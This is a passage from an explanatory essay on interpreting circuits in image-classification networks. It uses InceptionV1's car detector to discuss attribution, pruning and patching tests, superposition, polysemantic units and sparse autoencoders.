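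Across ten random classes and three networks, the number of concepts per class peaked at about 20 roughly 30% to 40% of the way through the network, then fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. To check that the concepts matter, Kowal and colleagues suppressed one concept in each of four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. To check the connections, they averaged the strengths along all paths from a concept to the class. Concepts with higher averages tended to produce higher class scores when the network received only their regions of the image. This correlation is measured at the network's output and doesn't test any single link, such as the one from wheels to a wheel on the road.

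### Circuits from a single photograph

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) return to single units but look for many small circuits in one photograph instead of one circuit for a whole class. They start with every unit that responds more strongly to the photograph than to about 99% of other images. They then move up layer by layer from each of these units, adding any unit that passes two tests.

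In the first test, one sets the lower unit $s$ to zero and measures how far the activation of each unit $t$ in the next layer falls. The method ignores increases and divides each drop by the sum of all drops. The second test compares the sets of images, $T_s$ and $T_t$, to which the two units respond most strongly:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|T_s\cap T_t|}{|T_s|}$$

Kwon and colleagues added this test because a unit can depend strongly on a seemingly unrelated one, and nobody can interpret such a link. A connection counts only if it has both an unusually large drop and an above-average overlap.

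The overlap test could miss connections in circuits that build objects from parts. A wheel unit may respond most strongly to close-ups of bicycle wheels, while the car detector responds most strongly to whole cars. The two sets might share few images even if the car detector relies on the wheel unit. Most pairs of units probably share almost no images, so the average overlap is likely to be low, and a modest overlap might be enough for the link to pass. Even so, the test favours connections between units that detect the same concept over connections that combine different parts into a new one.

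The method extracted 17 circuits in ResNet-50 from a photograph of a scoreboard. These included circuits for the sky, flags and a clock. It also found a wheel circuit shared by photographs of tanks, minibuses and moving vans, so ResNet-50 apparently reuses its wheel units for several kinds of vehicle.

For 100 random photographs, Kwon and colleagues switched off all the units in the circuits they had found. In ResNet-50, the average class score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off the same number of random units lowered it only to 15.66, and switching off units from outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12. The circuits had less effect in MobileNetV3, a smaller network, where switching them off lowered the score from 17.34 to 12.95. These comparisons slightly favor the circuits, because the circuits start from units that are exceptionally active on the photograph, while many random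 units are barely active. Equally active units from outside the circuits would have been a stricter control.

A second experiment removed connections from the last block of ResNet-50 in order of importance. CLA's ranking did slightly better than the one from Kwon and colleagues' method. They argue that their method offers finer detail in return, and that CLA is restricted to relations relevant to a class. That restriction seems to come mainly from how people have used CLA, since its scores don't use any class output and its example images can show anything.

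The methods differ in what they connect and in what they need to be given:

| Method | Nodes | Strength of a connection | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Units | Size of the expanded kernel | None |
| CLA | The same number of units in each layer | Activation times gradient of the next unit's response | Examples of one concept |
| Pruning | Units needed by one chosen unit | Effect of a kernel on the chosen unit | A broad sample, or one image |
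| Visual Concept Connectome | Clusters of activation patterns | Share of regions that a nudge moves closer to the later concept | Photographs of one class |
| Granular Concept Circuits | Units | Drop after setting the lower unit to zero, filtered by shared top images | One photograph or several |

Only Rajaram and colleagues applied their method to the car circuit, and they used photographs of cars, which limits what they could find. Units for fur or leaves are mostly inactive on these images, so the scores don't show any inhibition that keeps 4c:447 inactive on a picture of a dog. Running CLA on pictures of dogs wouldn't reveal it either, because if the car detector's output is zero, the ReLU makes its gradient zero too, and every input gets a score of zero. Finding this inhibition would require looking at the detector's sum before the ReLU, as Hamblin and colleagues did when they found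 that corners inhibit the circle detector.

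## Testing whether the connections do the work

Attribution predicts what would happen if a connection changed. A researcher can check the prediction by changing the connection and running the network again. This is easy in software, since they can overwrite any weight or activation and leave everything else alone.

Two causal claims about the car detector, 4c:447, need testing. The first is that the window, body and wheel units in 4b activate it on photographs of cars. The second is that its activity helps the network reach labels such as "sports car". Either claim could be true without the other, but the main experiment on cars measured only the network's output, so it tests the two together.

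### Necessary, sufficient, complete

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing the circuit makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if the behaviour remains after everything else is removed. It is complete if nothing outside it contributes to the behaviour.

The toy car detector from the earlier sections shows how these come apart. Let windows and wheels both be active at 1 in their proper places, and take the window connection alone as the proposed circuit:

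| Bias | Activation in full | Without the window connection | With only the window connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a bias of −1.5, the window connection is necessary for any activity in the car detector but not sufficient. With a bias of −0.5, it is sufficient for some activity but not necessary. The connection is not complete at either bias, because the wheels also contribute.

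Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish. Suppose two separate groups of units each add 5 points to the score for "minivan", and the best competing label has 4 points. The label stays the same if a researcher keeps only one group or removes only one, and changes only if both are removed. A researcher who had found one group would conclude that it was sufficient but unnecessary, and would discover the other only by searching for it. Testing every combination is impractical, since even ten units have 1,024 possible subsets.

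### A banana's activations in a sports car's place

Rajaram and colleagues tested the fifteen-unit car circuit that Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA) had found in the original InceptionV1. They ran photographs of sports cars through the network but replaced the activations entering each path of the circuit with those from a randomly chosen photograph of a banana. This technique, called path patching, leaves the rest of the network's input unchanged, so the output should change only to the extent that the patched paths affect it.

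They measured the change with the KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the reference probability of class $c$ and $q_c$ is its probability after patching. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

For comparison, Rajaram and colleagues did the same with circuits of randomly chosen units, circuits based on the size of the weights, and circuits of units chosen for their attribution to the car classes in the output. The CLA circuit had a larger effect than any of them, though they show the sizes only in a chart. Beating output attribution is the most impressive result, because that method picks units for their influence on the labels that the test measures, while CLA never uses the labels.

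The test has two weaknesses as evidence about 4c:447. It patches the paths for fifteen units together, so the link from wheels to the car detector might account for much of the effect or hardly any. The KL divergence also doesn't show where the lost probability went. Suppose the network gives "sports car" a probability of 0.8, and "convertible" and "banana" 0.1 each. If patching lowers "sports car" to 0.5, the divergence is 0.24 whether the missing 0.3 goes to "convertible" or to "banana". The network would still recognize a car if it went to "convertible", but if it went to "banana", the patch might have added evidence for a banana.

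### CatFish

There is no ground truth for what the hidden units of a network trained on ImageNet represent, so Rajaram and colleagues built a data set, CatFish, in which the useful intermediate concepts are obvious. They chose ten ImageNet classes, including tabby cats, pyjamas, loafers and sports cars, and combined them into 20 pairs such as "tabby-pajama" and "sportscar-loafer". Each image contains one photograph from each of the two classes, shrunk to 100×100 pixels and placed without overlap on a plain 300×300 background. They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these images, 3,000 per pair.

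The retrained network has 20 output classes, one per pair. "Sports car" is no longer one of them, but detecting sports cars is still useful as an intermediate step toward a label, so its role is similar to that of 4c:447 in the original network.

To find the units for a concept, Rajaram and colleagues ran CLA on 25 images that each showed two examples of it, such as two tabbies. They did this in the network's last three layers and then cut the circuit by a procedure they call edge pruning ("edge" is the usual word for a connection in a network diagram):

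1. Run the image through the unchanged network and store the activations of the circuit's first two layers.
2. Set the circuit's units in the lower of these layers to zero.
3. Recompute the upper layer.
4. In the upper layer, restore the stored activation of every unit outside the circuit.
5. Run the rest of the network from there.

Step 4 makes this a test of connections. Setting a wheel unit to zero would remove that input from every unit that uses wheels, including any for buses or bicycles. With edge pruning, only the circuit's own units in the upper layer are affected. For the 2020 car circuit, the procedure would zero the window, body and wheel units, recompute 4c, and keep the new activations only for 4c:447. Any change in the label would then come from the three kernels that Olah's team drew. Rajaram and colleagues don't report that version of the test.

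Cutting the CLA circuits greatly reduced accuracy on CatFish pairs that contain the concept. It slightly raised accuracy on pairs without the concept, because the network stopped wrongly choosing pairs that contain it. Cutting the most active units had a clear but much smaller effect, and cutting random units had almost none.

The errors are more informative than the accuracy. After losing the sports-car circuit, the network was about equally likely to label an image of a sports car and a loafer as any of the pairs that include a loafer, such as "pajama-loafer" or "shoppingcart-loafer". So the loafer still determined half of the label, and the sports car no longer had any noticeable influence on the other half. General damage to the network would not produce such orderly mistakes. (It also means that perfect removal of a concept wouldn't bring accuracy to zero. Each concept appears in four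 pairs on average, so picking at random among the loafer pairs would be right about a quarter of the time.)

As Rajaram and colleagues removed larger versions of the tabby circuit, the probability of the correct pair fell gradually, as one would expect if many units jointly represent the concept.

This is good evidence that CLA finds units and connections the network needs for a concept, but weaker evidence that the network builds objects from parts. In a CatFish image, a tabby and a pair of pyjamas can appear anywhere, so the network doesn't need a spatial arrangement like windows above wheels. Pruning also cuts all the links between two groups of units at once, and some of those links may do nothing.

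In the same study, Rajaram and colleagues used a related intervention to repair a fault in CLIP. They overlaid photographs of traffic lights with text naming the wrong colour and asked CLIP whether each light was red or green. It was right only 3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They used 50 images to find a circuit for text and removed it, which cut 6% of the connections in layer 3 and raised accuracy to 87%. They tried three layers and a range of circuit sizes, so this result may be a favourable case.

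The intervention on CLIP provides less evidence about connections than edge pruning does. At each layer of the circuit, its published pseudocode zeroes the circuit's units and restores all other units to their original activations. The effect on the rest of the network therefore depends only on which units are zeroed in the circuit's last layer. The result shows that those units carry the influence of the text, but it doesn't test how they get it from the layers below.

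### Circuits chosen by the size of their weights

Rajaram and colleagues also tried selecting units in the CatFish network by the size of their weights, citing the 2020 essay as their model. Cutting these units had a negligible effect, as did cutting random ones. Taken at face value, this result casts doubt on the car circuit, since Olah's team found its three inputs by ranking weights.

But the two procedures may differ in their starting point. Olah's team ranked only the inputs to a unit they had already labelled as a car detector. Without such a unit to start from, ranking a whole layer by weight would select the same units for tabbies as for sports cars, and no single set of units could selectively remove each concept in turn. Rajaram and colleagues don't explain how their weight-based selection took the concept into account, and if it didn't, it was almost bound to fail.

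Hamblin and colleagues also found that weight size did worse than gradient-based scores, and their comparison is fairer in this respect because it started from a chosen unit. The banana test also counts against ranking by weight size, and it used the original network and real photographs of cars. If the weight-based circuit in that test included the window, body and wheel units, which CLA also selected, the additional effect of the CLA circuit must come from units that the weight ranking left out. That would be evidence that the 2020 circuit is incomplete, but not that its three connections are wrong.

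So weight size alone seems to be a poor way to decide which units matter for a concept. Reading weights is still useful for understanding how a unit combines the inputs that matter. CLA sums its scores over all positions, so its output doesn't show the layout that is visible in the kernels.

### Keeping only the circuit

The experiments on sports cars and CatFish test whether the connections are necessary. Researchers can test whether they are sufficient by keeping the circuit and deleting the rest of the network, as Hamblin and colleagues did when they pruned networks down to the parts that a single unit depends on.

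Andrade (2025) applied the idea to output classes, pruning the weights with the lowest scores first to obtain a separate circuit for each class. The test for a class such as "minivan" replaces the full network's activation for that output with the pruned network's and checks whether the image still gets the right label. Pruning continues until this accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. The test images must include other things as well as minivans, because a circuit that gave every image an enormous "minivan" score would still label every minivan correctly.

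A sufficient circuit can also settle what a puzzling unit responds to. One unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer is highly active on both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The unit might detect a subtle property they share, or it might combine two unrelated detectors. Hamblin and colleagues pruned the network once to preserve the response to terriers and once to preserve the response to cylinders. If the unit detected a shared property, each circuit should have worked for both kinds of image. But as they removed more kernels, each circuit lost its response to the other kind of image well before it lost the response it was pruned to preserve. The two circuits used the same kernels in the first layer and increasingly different ones in later layers.

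As a control, they mixed the terriers and cylinders, split the mixture into random halves, and pruned a circuit for each half. These circuits overlapped heavily, and each worked about as well on the other half as on its own. The separation between terriers and cylinders was therefore not an artefact of pruning on two different sets of images.

The same experiment could help explain the AlexNet unit that responds to wheels, legs and paws. If a circuit pruned for wheels also preserved the response to paws, the unit would probably detect a property that wheels and paws share.

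### Curve detectors written by hand

A more demanding test of sufficiency is to replace the trained weights with new ones written from one's understanding of the circuit. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits* for the curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1.

Researchers wrote a small Python program that fills in the weights of an otherwise empty network. According to Olah, it recreates hundreds of units over five layers, ending in the curve detectors. The circuit has roughly 50,000 weights. It combines units for simple edges into units for lines and slight curves, then combines those into units for full curves. At each step, a unit gets positive weights from line or curve units that lie along the shape it should detect.

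Writing 50,000 weights by hand is less work than it sounds because most of them repeat. The network contains rotated copies of almost the same detector, so someone who understands the detector for one orientation can generate the others by rotation. This reduces what they have to understand by a factor of about fifty.

Cammarata and colleagues then tested both sets of detectors on synthetic curves of many radii and orientations. The hand-written detectors responded approximately like the trained ones across the range. They handled the colours and textures of ordinary images less well than the trained circuit, which has additional machinery for them.

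This is the best evidence so far that people can read an algorithm from the weights of this network. If they had misunderstood the connections, the new detectors would probably have responded to the wrong orientations or to very little. A different algorithm could produce similar responses to drawn curves, so the match alone doesn't prove that InceptionV1 detects curves this way. But the program's design was taken from the trained weights, and a wrong design would be unlikely to work.

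The account can also be incomplete despite the match. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. These small networks describe each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a larger collection, and a feature may be a pattern over several units. Gorton found additional curve detectors that are not apparent from single units and that fill gaps in the known family. So even in InceptionV1's most closely studied circuit, researchers who looked at units one at a time had missed part of the curve signal.

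The car detector has had no such test, and it would be harder to rebuild because it is several layers further up and takes input from wheel and window detectors that are themselves complicated. Rotating one detector to make another would save little work here, since wheel and window detectors aren't rotated versions of each other.

### Removing the right-facing head

If the dog-head circuit has a separate pathway for each direction, removing a unit from the right-facing pathway should impair recognition of animals facing right but have little effect on recognition of animals facing other directions. Olah reported in his 2020 talk that when his team removed the unit for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right.

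The prediction is specific enough to be worth testing, because a network that merely added up snouts, eyes and fur would have no unit whose removal affected the recognition of animals facing only one direction. However, Olah's slides don't give error rates or the result for animals facing left, and without the left-facing result we can't tell a specific effect from general damage. Mirrored photographs would be an ideal control, because mirroring reverses the animal's direction and changes nothing else.

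The same circuit shows how removing a unit can hide its importance. In the invented formula for $U$ from the earlier section, each pathway subtracts $k$ times the other's evidence from its own, with negative results set to zero, and a later unit adds the two results. Suppose a dog faces right, so $R=1$, but its ears give some misleading evidence for a left-facing head, so $L=0.5$. With $k=1$, the left pathway outputs zero and the right pathway outputs 0.5, so $U=0.5$ and all of it comes from the right pathway. If we remove the right-facing evidence by setting $R$ to zero, the left pathway is no longer inhibited and outputs 0.5, so $U$ is still 0.5.

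Edge pruning prevents this kind of compensation between units of the upper layer, because it restores everything outside the circuit. Compensation can still happen in later layers. For example, if a unit in 4d inhibits its neighbours in 4e when it detects a car, those neighbours may become active once the car signal disappears.

### What replaces a removed activation

To remove a unit's influence, one has to put some other number in place of its activation, and the choice can change the result.

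Zero is an obvious replacement value for the activation of a wheel unit, which is presumably zero on many photographs anyway, but it is a bad choice for a unit that is always active. Suppose a unit in 4b stays near 5 on every image and has a weight of −0.4 into the car detector. It always subtracts about 2 from the sum, so it works like part of the bias and carries no information about cars. Setting it to zero raises the sum by about 2 on every image and might make the car detector respond to a meadow. An experimenter could easily mistake the unit for a meadow detector. Replacing its activation with its average of 5 would correctly leave the sum almost unchanged.

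Values that are plausible individually can still form a combination that no photograph would produce. In edge pruning, the car detector receives no input from the wheel detectors, while every other unit in 4c receives it as usual. The later layers were never trained on such a combination, so some of the change in the output may come from the combination itself rather than from the missing wheel input.

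Activations from a real image, such as the banana, are at least values that the network produces by itself, but the result then depends on which image is used. If it were a pickup, the window and wheel units would stay active and the car circuit would look unimportant. The banana differs from the car in shininess, background and outline as well as in having no wheels. A copy of the car photograph with the wheels painted over would isolate the wheels much better.

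Sheng and Fu (2026) point out the same problem in language model research in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. In a well-known task, a model has to work out which of two named people receives something. Which components appear necessary can depend on whether researchers create the reference sentence by swapping the two names or by changing the wording. The change in behaviour alone doesn't show whether these components belong to the mechanism or only respond to whatever the reference sentence left unchanged.

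### Circuits that change with the photographs

Methods such as CLA need example images, and a slightly different set of examples can lead to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of crocodile photographs, a few of which happen to include a bird. A unit for birds may then enter the crocodile circuit even though it has nothing to do with crocodiles.

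Their remedy works with any discovery method. They delete images at random from the example set, run the method on what is left, and repeat this many times. A unit that the method selects almost every time goes into the circuit, and one that it almost never selects stays out. Units in between remain undecided, which in practice leaves them out of the final circuit too.

This comes with a guarantee, and the reasoning behind it is short. Let $p_{\text{del}}$ be the probability of deleting any given image, and let $\tau$ be the share of runs in which a unit must appear to get into the circuit. Suppose someone changes $r$ images. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, the random deletion removes all the changed images, and the method then receives exactly what it would have received before. The unit's share can therefore fall by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. It stays at or above one half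 as long as

$$\tau-\big(1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\big)\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

is the largest number of changes that the guarantee covers. With $\tau=0.95$ and a 90% chance of deletion, that is five images. With a 50% chance of deletion it is zero, so a useful guarantee requires throwing away most of the images in each run. (Since one can only estimate the shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.)

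Anani and colleagues tested this on two ResNets and a vision transformer, using ImageNet and four collections of unusual or altered images. They kept only the circuit and measured how well it still classified, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient. On the unusual images, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones while using up to 41% fewer units. In a language model, they needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. These are the best cases, but they suggest that a fair number of units in ordinary circuits are included only because of the particular examples used to find them. The crocodile circuit kept a unit for teeth, dropped the one for birds, and was 94% accurate.

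A stable unit can still be the wrong one. Most photographs of cars show a road, so replacing five images out of a hundred would not rule out a unit that detects asphalt. Revealing the error would require photographs of cars on grass or in showrooms, rather than more resampling of the same photographs.

Sheng and Fu show that how similar two circuits appear also depends on which parts are compared. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. The circuits had little in common when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance, but the overlap was high among the ten highest-scoring attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

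Much of the high overlap came from ties. For example, if the same 20 heads share the top score in both models, a rule that always takes the first ten in numerical order picks identical sets, and the overlap is 100%. Drawing ten of the 20 at random for each model instead gives two sets that share five heads on average, or about a third of all the heads selected. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap dropped sharply.

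Their work also includes a removal test much like the one on CatFish. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for single rules. Removing them from the model with sparse weights made it worse at the combined proofs but largely preserved its accuracy on the simple ones. Although this result concerns proofs rather than pictures, one would look for similarly selective damage after cutting the links between the wheel and car units. The wheel and window units should keep working even though the model can no longer combine them.

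Sheng and Fu also cite work arguing that one task can have several circuits that share few components and each preserve the behaviour. If that is true of cars, the windows-and-wheels circuit could pass a sufficiency test and still be only one of several circuits that produce the same label. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) found in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* that fine-tuning can alter a reported visual circuit while largely preserving the network's behaviour.

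## What happens to the car signal after the car detector

In layer 4d, Olah and colleagues found the car signal from 4c:447 in several units that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than in a single unit that refines it. They call it superposition when a layer stores a feature as a pattern over several units that also carry other features. Each of these dog units is polysemantic because it also responds to cars.

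### Dog units, a cat unit and other car units

One layer later, the polysemantic unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, much as the dog units in 4d combine cars with dogs. Its car signal may not come from the car detector 4c:447, however, because 4e:55 responds to car fronts, and windows above wheels best describe a car seen from the side. A windscreen above two front tyres would still partly match that pattern. Tracing the inputs of 4e:55 back through 4d would show how much of its response to car fronts depends on 4c:447.

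The car units that Rajaram and colleagues found in 4d are harder to reconcile with the 2020 account. These could be the dog units, since a dog unit that also responds to cars would look like a car unit in a search that uses only photographs of cars. But they illustrate each unit with the images that activate it most. If those images came from all of ImageNet, the ones for units that mainly detect dogs should have shown dogs.

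So 4d probably does have some units that respond mainly to cars. They may be narrower than 4c:447, detecting car fronts or pickups for example, and 4d could still lack a unit for cars in general. If even one of them responds to cars in general, the claim that 4d has no pure car detector is wrong. The car signal could still enter the dog units, but it would be harder to argue that this happens to save units. Most of these questions could be answered by recording how all 528 units in 4d respond to photographs of cars, dogs and other things, at moderate as well as high activations.

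### How two units can store three features

Mixing cars into dog units seems to destroy information, but a later layer can often separate them again. In this invented example, a labrador sets unit A to 1, a poodle sets unit B to 1, and a car sets both to 0.8. If two of them appear together, their effects add up. Three units in the next layer try to recover the original features:

| Photograph | A | B | Car: ReLU(A + B − 1.2) | Labrador: ReLU(A − B) | Poodle: ReLU(B − A) |
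|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Labrador and poodle | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Labrador and car | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |

The network recovers the features correctly in the first three rows, although two units carry three features. The labrador and poodle together produce a false car signal twice as strong as a real car's, and the network recovers neither dog. When the labrador is next to a car, the network recovers both, but the car signal is much too strong.

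The recovery also depends on signal strength. A labrador that sets A to 1.5 produces a weak false car signal of 0.3, and a car at half strength sets both units to 0.4 and is not detected.

Olah and colleagues give the condition that cars and dogs must not occur together. More generally, features that share units must rarely be active at the same time. The worst pair in the example is a labrador and a poodle, which together produce a false car signal. If labradors, poodles and cars each appear in 1% of photographs, independently of one another, both dogs appear together in one photograph in 10,000, so photographs with a car outnumber those with a false car signal by 100 to 1. If each appeared in half of all photographs, a quarter would contain both dogs and the scheme would be useless.

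ImageNet suits this kind of storage because most of its photographs have one main subject. Each unit also has a separate activation at each position in the image, so objects that are far apart interfere less. Interference would be a bigger problem in a photograph of a dog looking out of a car window, where the two are close together.

Spreading the car signal over more dog units makes cars and dogs less likely to be confused. Suppose ten units each detect a different breed with an activation of 1, and a car sets all ten to 0.4. A later unit adds up all ten and subtracts 1.5. A car gives 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, a single dog gives zero, and two different dogs give a false car signal of only 0.5. To recover a breed, another unit can subtract the average of the other nine units from that breed's unit. A car then gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, while two dogs together each give 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. This may be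 why the car signal goes into several dog units rather than one or two.

A layer of 528 units can represent many such patterns. At most 528 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but Olah and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. If each feature used ten of the 528 units, there would be more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of ten, and two sets chosen at random would share a unit only about one time in six.

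### Is the mixing deliberate?

Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate". They argue that InceptionV1 had already separated cars from everything else in layer 4c before mixing the car signal with other features. A network could not avoid mixed units if its detection of cars and dogs were too intertwined, but they argue that this was not the case here. They believe the mixing frees units for more important tasks.

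A network has no intentions, so "deliberate" has to mean something like "favoured by training because it lowers the error". The pure unit in 4c is good evidence that the network could separate cars from dogs. It is much weaker evidence that mixing them again lowered the error, because there are other ways the mixture could have come about:

- The dog units may respond to something that cars and dogs share, such as two dark round shapes side by side, which could be eyes or headlights. There would then be no mixture of unrelated features.
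- The mixture may be a side effect of the bottlenecks in 4d, since a dog unit that reads a bottleneck channel also gets any car signal in it.
- It may be left over from the start of training. The weights from 4c into 4d began at random values, and if a weight from cars to a dog unit does little harm, training has little reason to remove it.

Only the first of these conflicts with the claim that the units are polysemantic. If either of the other two is right, the units are polysemantic but the mixture has no benefit.

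Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition because it lowers the error. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of $n$ features through a smaller number of dimensions, $m$, and then reconstruct the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b),\qquad L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The importance $I_i$ determines how much an error in that feature counts. One experiment had 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before, and only five dimensions.

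When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, beginning with less important ones. A version without the ReLU always stored exactly five. The simplest arrangement put two features on one dimension with opposite signs, so that $h=x_1-x_2$. The network can then recover each feature with a ReLU as long as only one is active. The labrador and poodle units in the table work the same way.

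Storing another feature in the toy networks was useful but added interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Rare features interfere less because few are active at once, and a negative bias removes any small interference that remains. The −1.2 bias in the invented car unit does this.

Two further results resemble the car case. The toy networks tended to put features that never occurred together where they interfere, with opposite signs where possible. Cars and dogs almost never occur together in ImageNet. Elhage and colleagues also added a ReLU to the middle layer, so that its dimensions became units like those of InceptionV1, and some of the trained networks had both pure and mixed units. It is therefore not surprising that a layer has a pure car detector and many polysemantic units.

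All this makes the 2020 explanation more plausible, but Elhage and colleagues think it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Their toy networks had to reconstruct every feature with too few dimensions, whereas a classifier can discard features it doesn't need. InceptionV1 also has slightly more units in 4d than in 4c (528 against 512), so a shortage of units in 4d would require more features there than in 4c. This is possible, for instance if 4d starts to distinguish more kinds of dog, but nobody has counted the features.

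A direct test would be to remove the kernels that connect 4c:447 to the dog units of 4d and leave everything else intact. If the scores for minivans and cabs fell, later layers would be using the car signal in those units, which would be evidence that the signal isn't a harmless leftover. If those scores stayed the same and the dog classes improved, the mixing of car and dog signals would look accidental. Results in between would be hard to interpret, because car information can also reach the labels through the other car units in 4d.

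### What mixing does to a circuit

Reading a circuit from its weights depends on correct labels, and in a mixed layer every label is incomplete. In the two-unit example, the car unit has a weight of 1 from both A and B. It responds to cars but not to either dog breed alone, yet someone who knew A only as "labrador" and B only as "poodle" would conclude from the weights that it detects either breed.

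The solution is to connect features instead of units. If feature $f$ activates unit $i$ at strength $p_{fi}$, and unit $i$ has weight $w_i$ into some later unit, the weight from the feature to that unit is

$$w_f=\sum_i p_{fi}\,w_i$$

The car unit receives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 from cars and 1 from each breed. The labrador unit, whose weights are 1 and −1, receives 1 from labradors, −1 from poodles and 0 from cars. The negative weight from B looks like competition between two breeds, but it also cancels the car signal.

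When two units have five meanings each, all 25 connections between those meanings depend on the same weight, so training can't adjust one connection without changing the others, except by compensating through other units. Even with the correct list of features, the circuit therefore contains unwanted connections. For example, the weight of 1 from labradors to the car unit exists only because labradors and cars share a unit, and the network has to cancel its effect with a bias.

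Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They revisited the toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature should connect only to itself, so they knew which connections were real. When they trained two networks from different random starting points, the real connections were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a size threshold couldn't separate them. They present this as an informal note and ask readers to have low confidence in it. If the result applies to InceptionV1, some of the thousands of small weights into 4c:447 may be real evidence about cars and others may be interference, and we couldn't tell which from their size alone.

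### Splitting a unit by what drives it

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could "unfold" a network into pure features or train networks that don't mix them. Since then, researchers have mostly left the network as it is and tried to separate the features after training.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from the idea that a unit with two meanings should have two sets of inputs. A dog unit in 4d, for example, should respond to a dog because of units for fur and snouts, and to a car because of 4c:447. For each of the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly, the method lists the estimated contribution of every unit in the layer below, calculated as activation times gradient. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts these lists into a chosen number of groups, usually two, and each group becomes a "virtual" unit. To explain why the unit responds to a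 new image, the method computes that image's list and picks the nearest group.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the last hidden layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. One unit of ResNet-50 responded to both printed letters and orcas, and another to both badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. The method separated each unit's two meanings. To assess purity across the layer, they cropped each image to the part that mattered for the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. By this measure, most of ResNet-50's 2,048 units were fairly pure, and a few hundred were clearly mixed.

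Clustering by contributions gave better-separated groups than clustering by the layer's activations, in all three networks and for two to five groups. This seems to be because activations reflect everything in the photograph. For example, one unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its activation-based groups depended partly on whether the photograph also contained an aeroplane or a boat, which had nothing to do with the unit.

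The algorithm always returns as many groups as the user requests, so it splits even a pure unit, and it separates a unit with three meanings badly if the user requests only two groups. CLIP is also an imperfect measure of purity. One unit apparently detects the same triangular shape in toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP put the windmills and dogs in separate groups.

The restriction to the top 100 images may be a bigger problem for the car signal. If a unit in 4d responds strongly to dogs and moderately to cars, all 100 images could show dogs, and the method would miss the car response. Photographs of cars could be added by hand, but each dog unit would then yield its own small component for cars, and someone would have to discover that these components belong to one signal.

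Hamblin and colleagues tested more directly whether a polysemantic unit's two responses come from different computations. Pruning separated one AlexNet unit's responses to terriers and metal cylinders, and another's responses to monkey faces and written text. This is evidence against a hidden shared property in those two units, but not against a bottleneck effect or a leftover from training, since either would also add the second response by a separate route.

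Their choice of units also makes the result look more general than it is. They collected the 300 image patches that activated each unit most and looked for units whose patches formed distinct clusters in the whole layer's activations. A unit whose patches shared a subtle property would be less likely to pass that filter. They also used the version of AlexNet with many kernels near zero. Its circuits may be easier to separate, and its accuracy was lower than the original's (53.0% against 56.6%). To test the dog units in 4d, one would prune once for dogs and once for cars, then check whether the car circuit still runs through 4c:447.

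### Looking for the pattern instead of the unit

If the car signal is a pattern over many dog units, splitting the units one at a time is an awkward way to find it. Sparse autoencoders, with which Gorton found the missing curve detectors, look for such patterns directly. They approximate the activations $x$ of a layer at one position by

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the pattern of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. Training penalizes the total activity, so only a few features should be active at a time.

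In the two-unit example, the car's activations of 0.8 and 0.8 could come from a car feature or from a labrador and a poodle at 0.8 each. If all patterns have length 1, the car feature needs an activity of 1.13 and the two dogs need 1.6 in total, so the autoencoder's penalty correctly favours the car. But if a real labrador and poodle set both units to 1, the car feature needs 1.41 and the dogs need 2, so the penalty wrongly favours the car. The autoencoder can't correct this error because the units no longer hold the information that would distinguish a car from two dogs.

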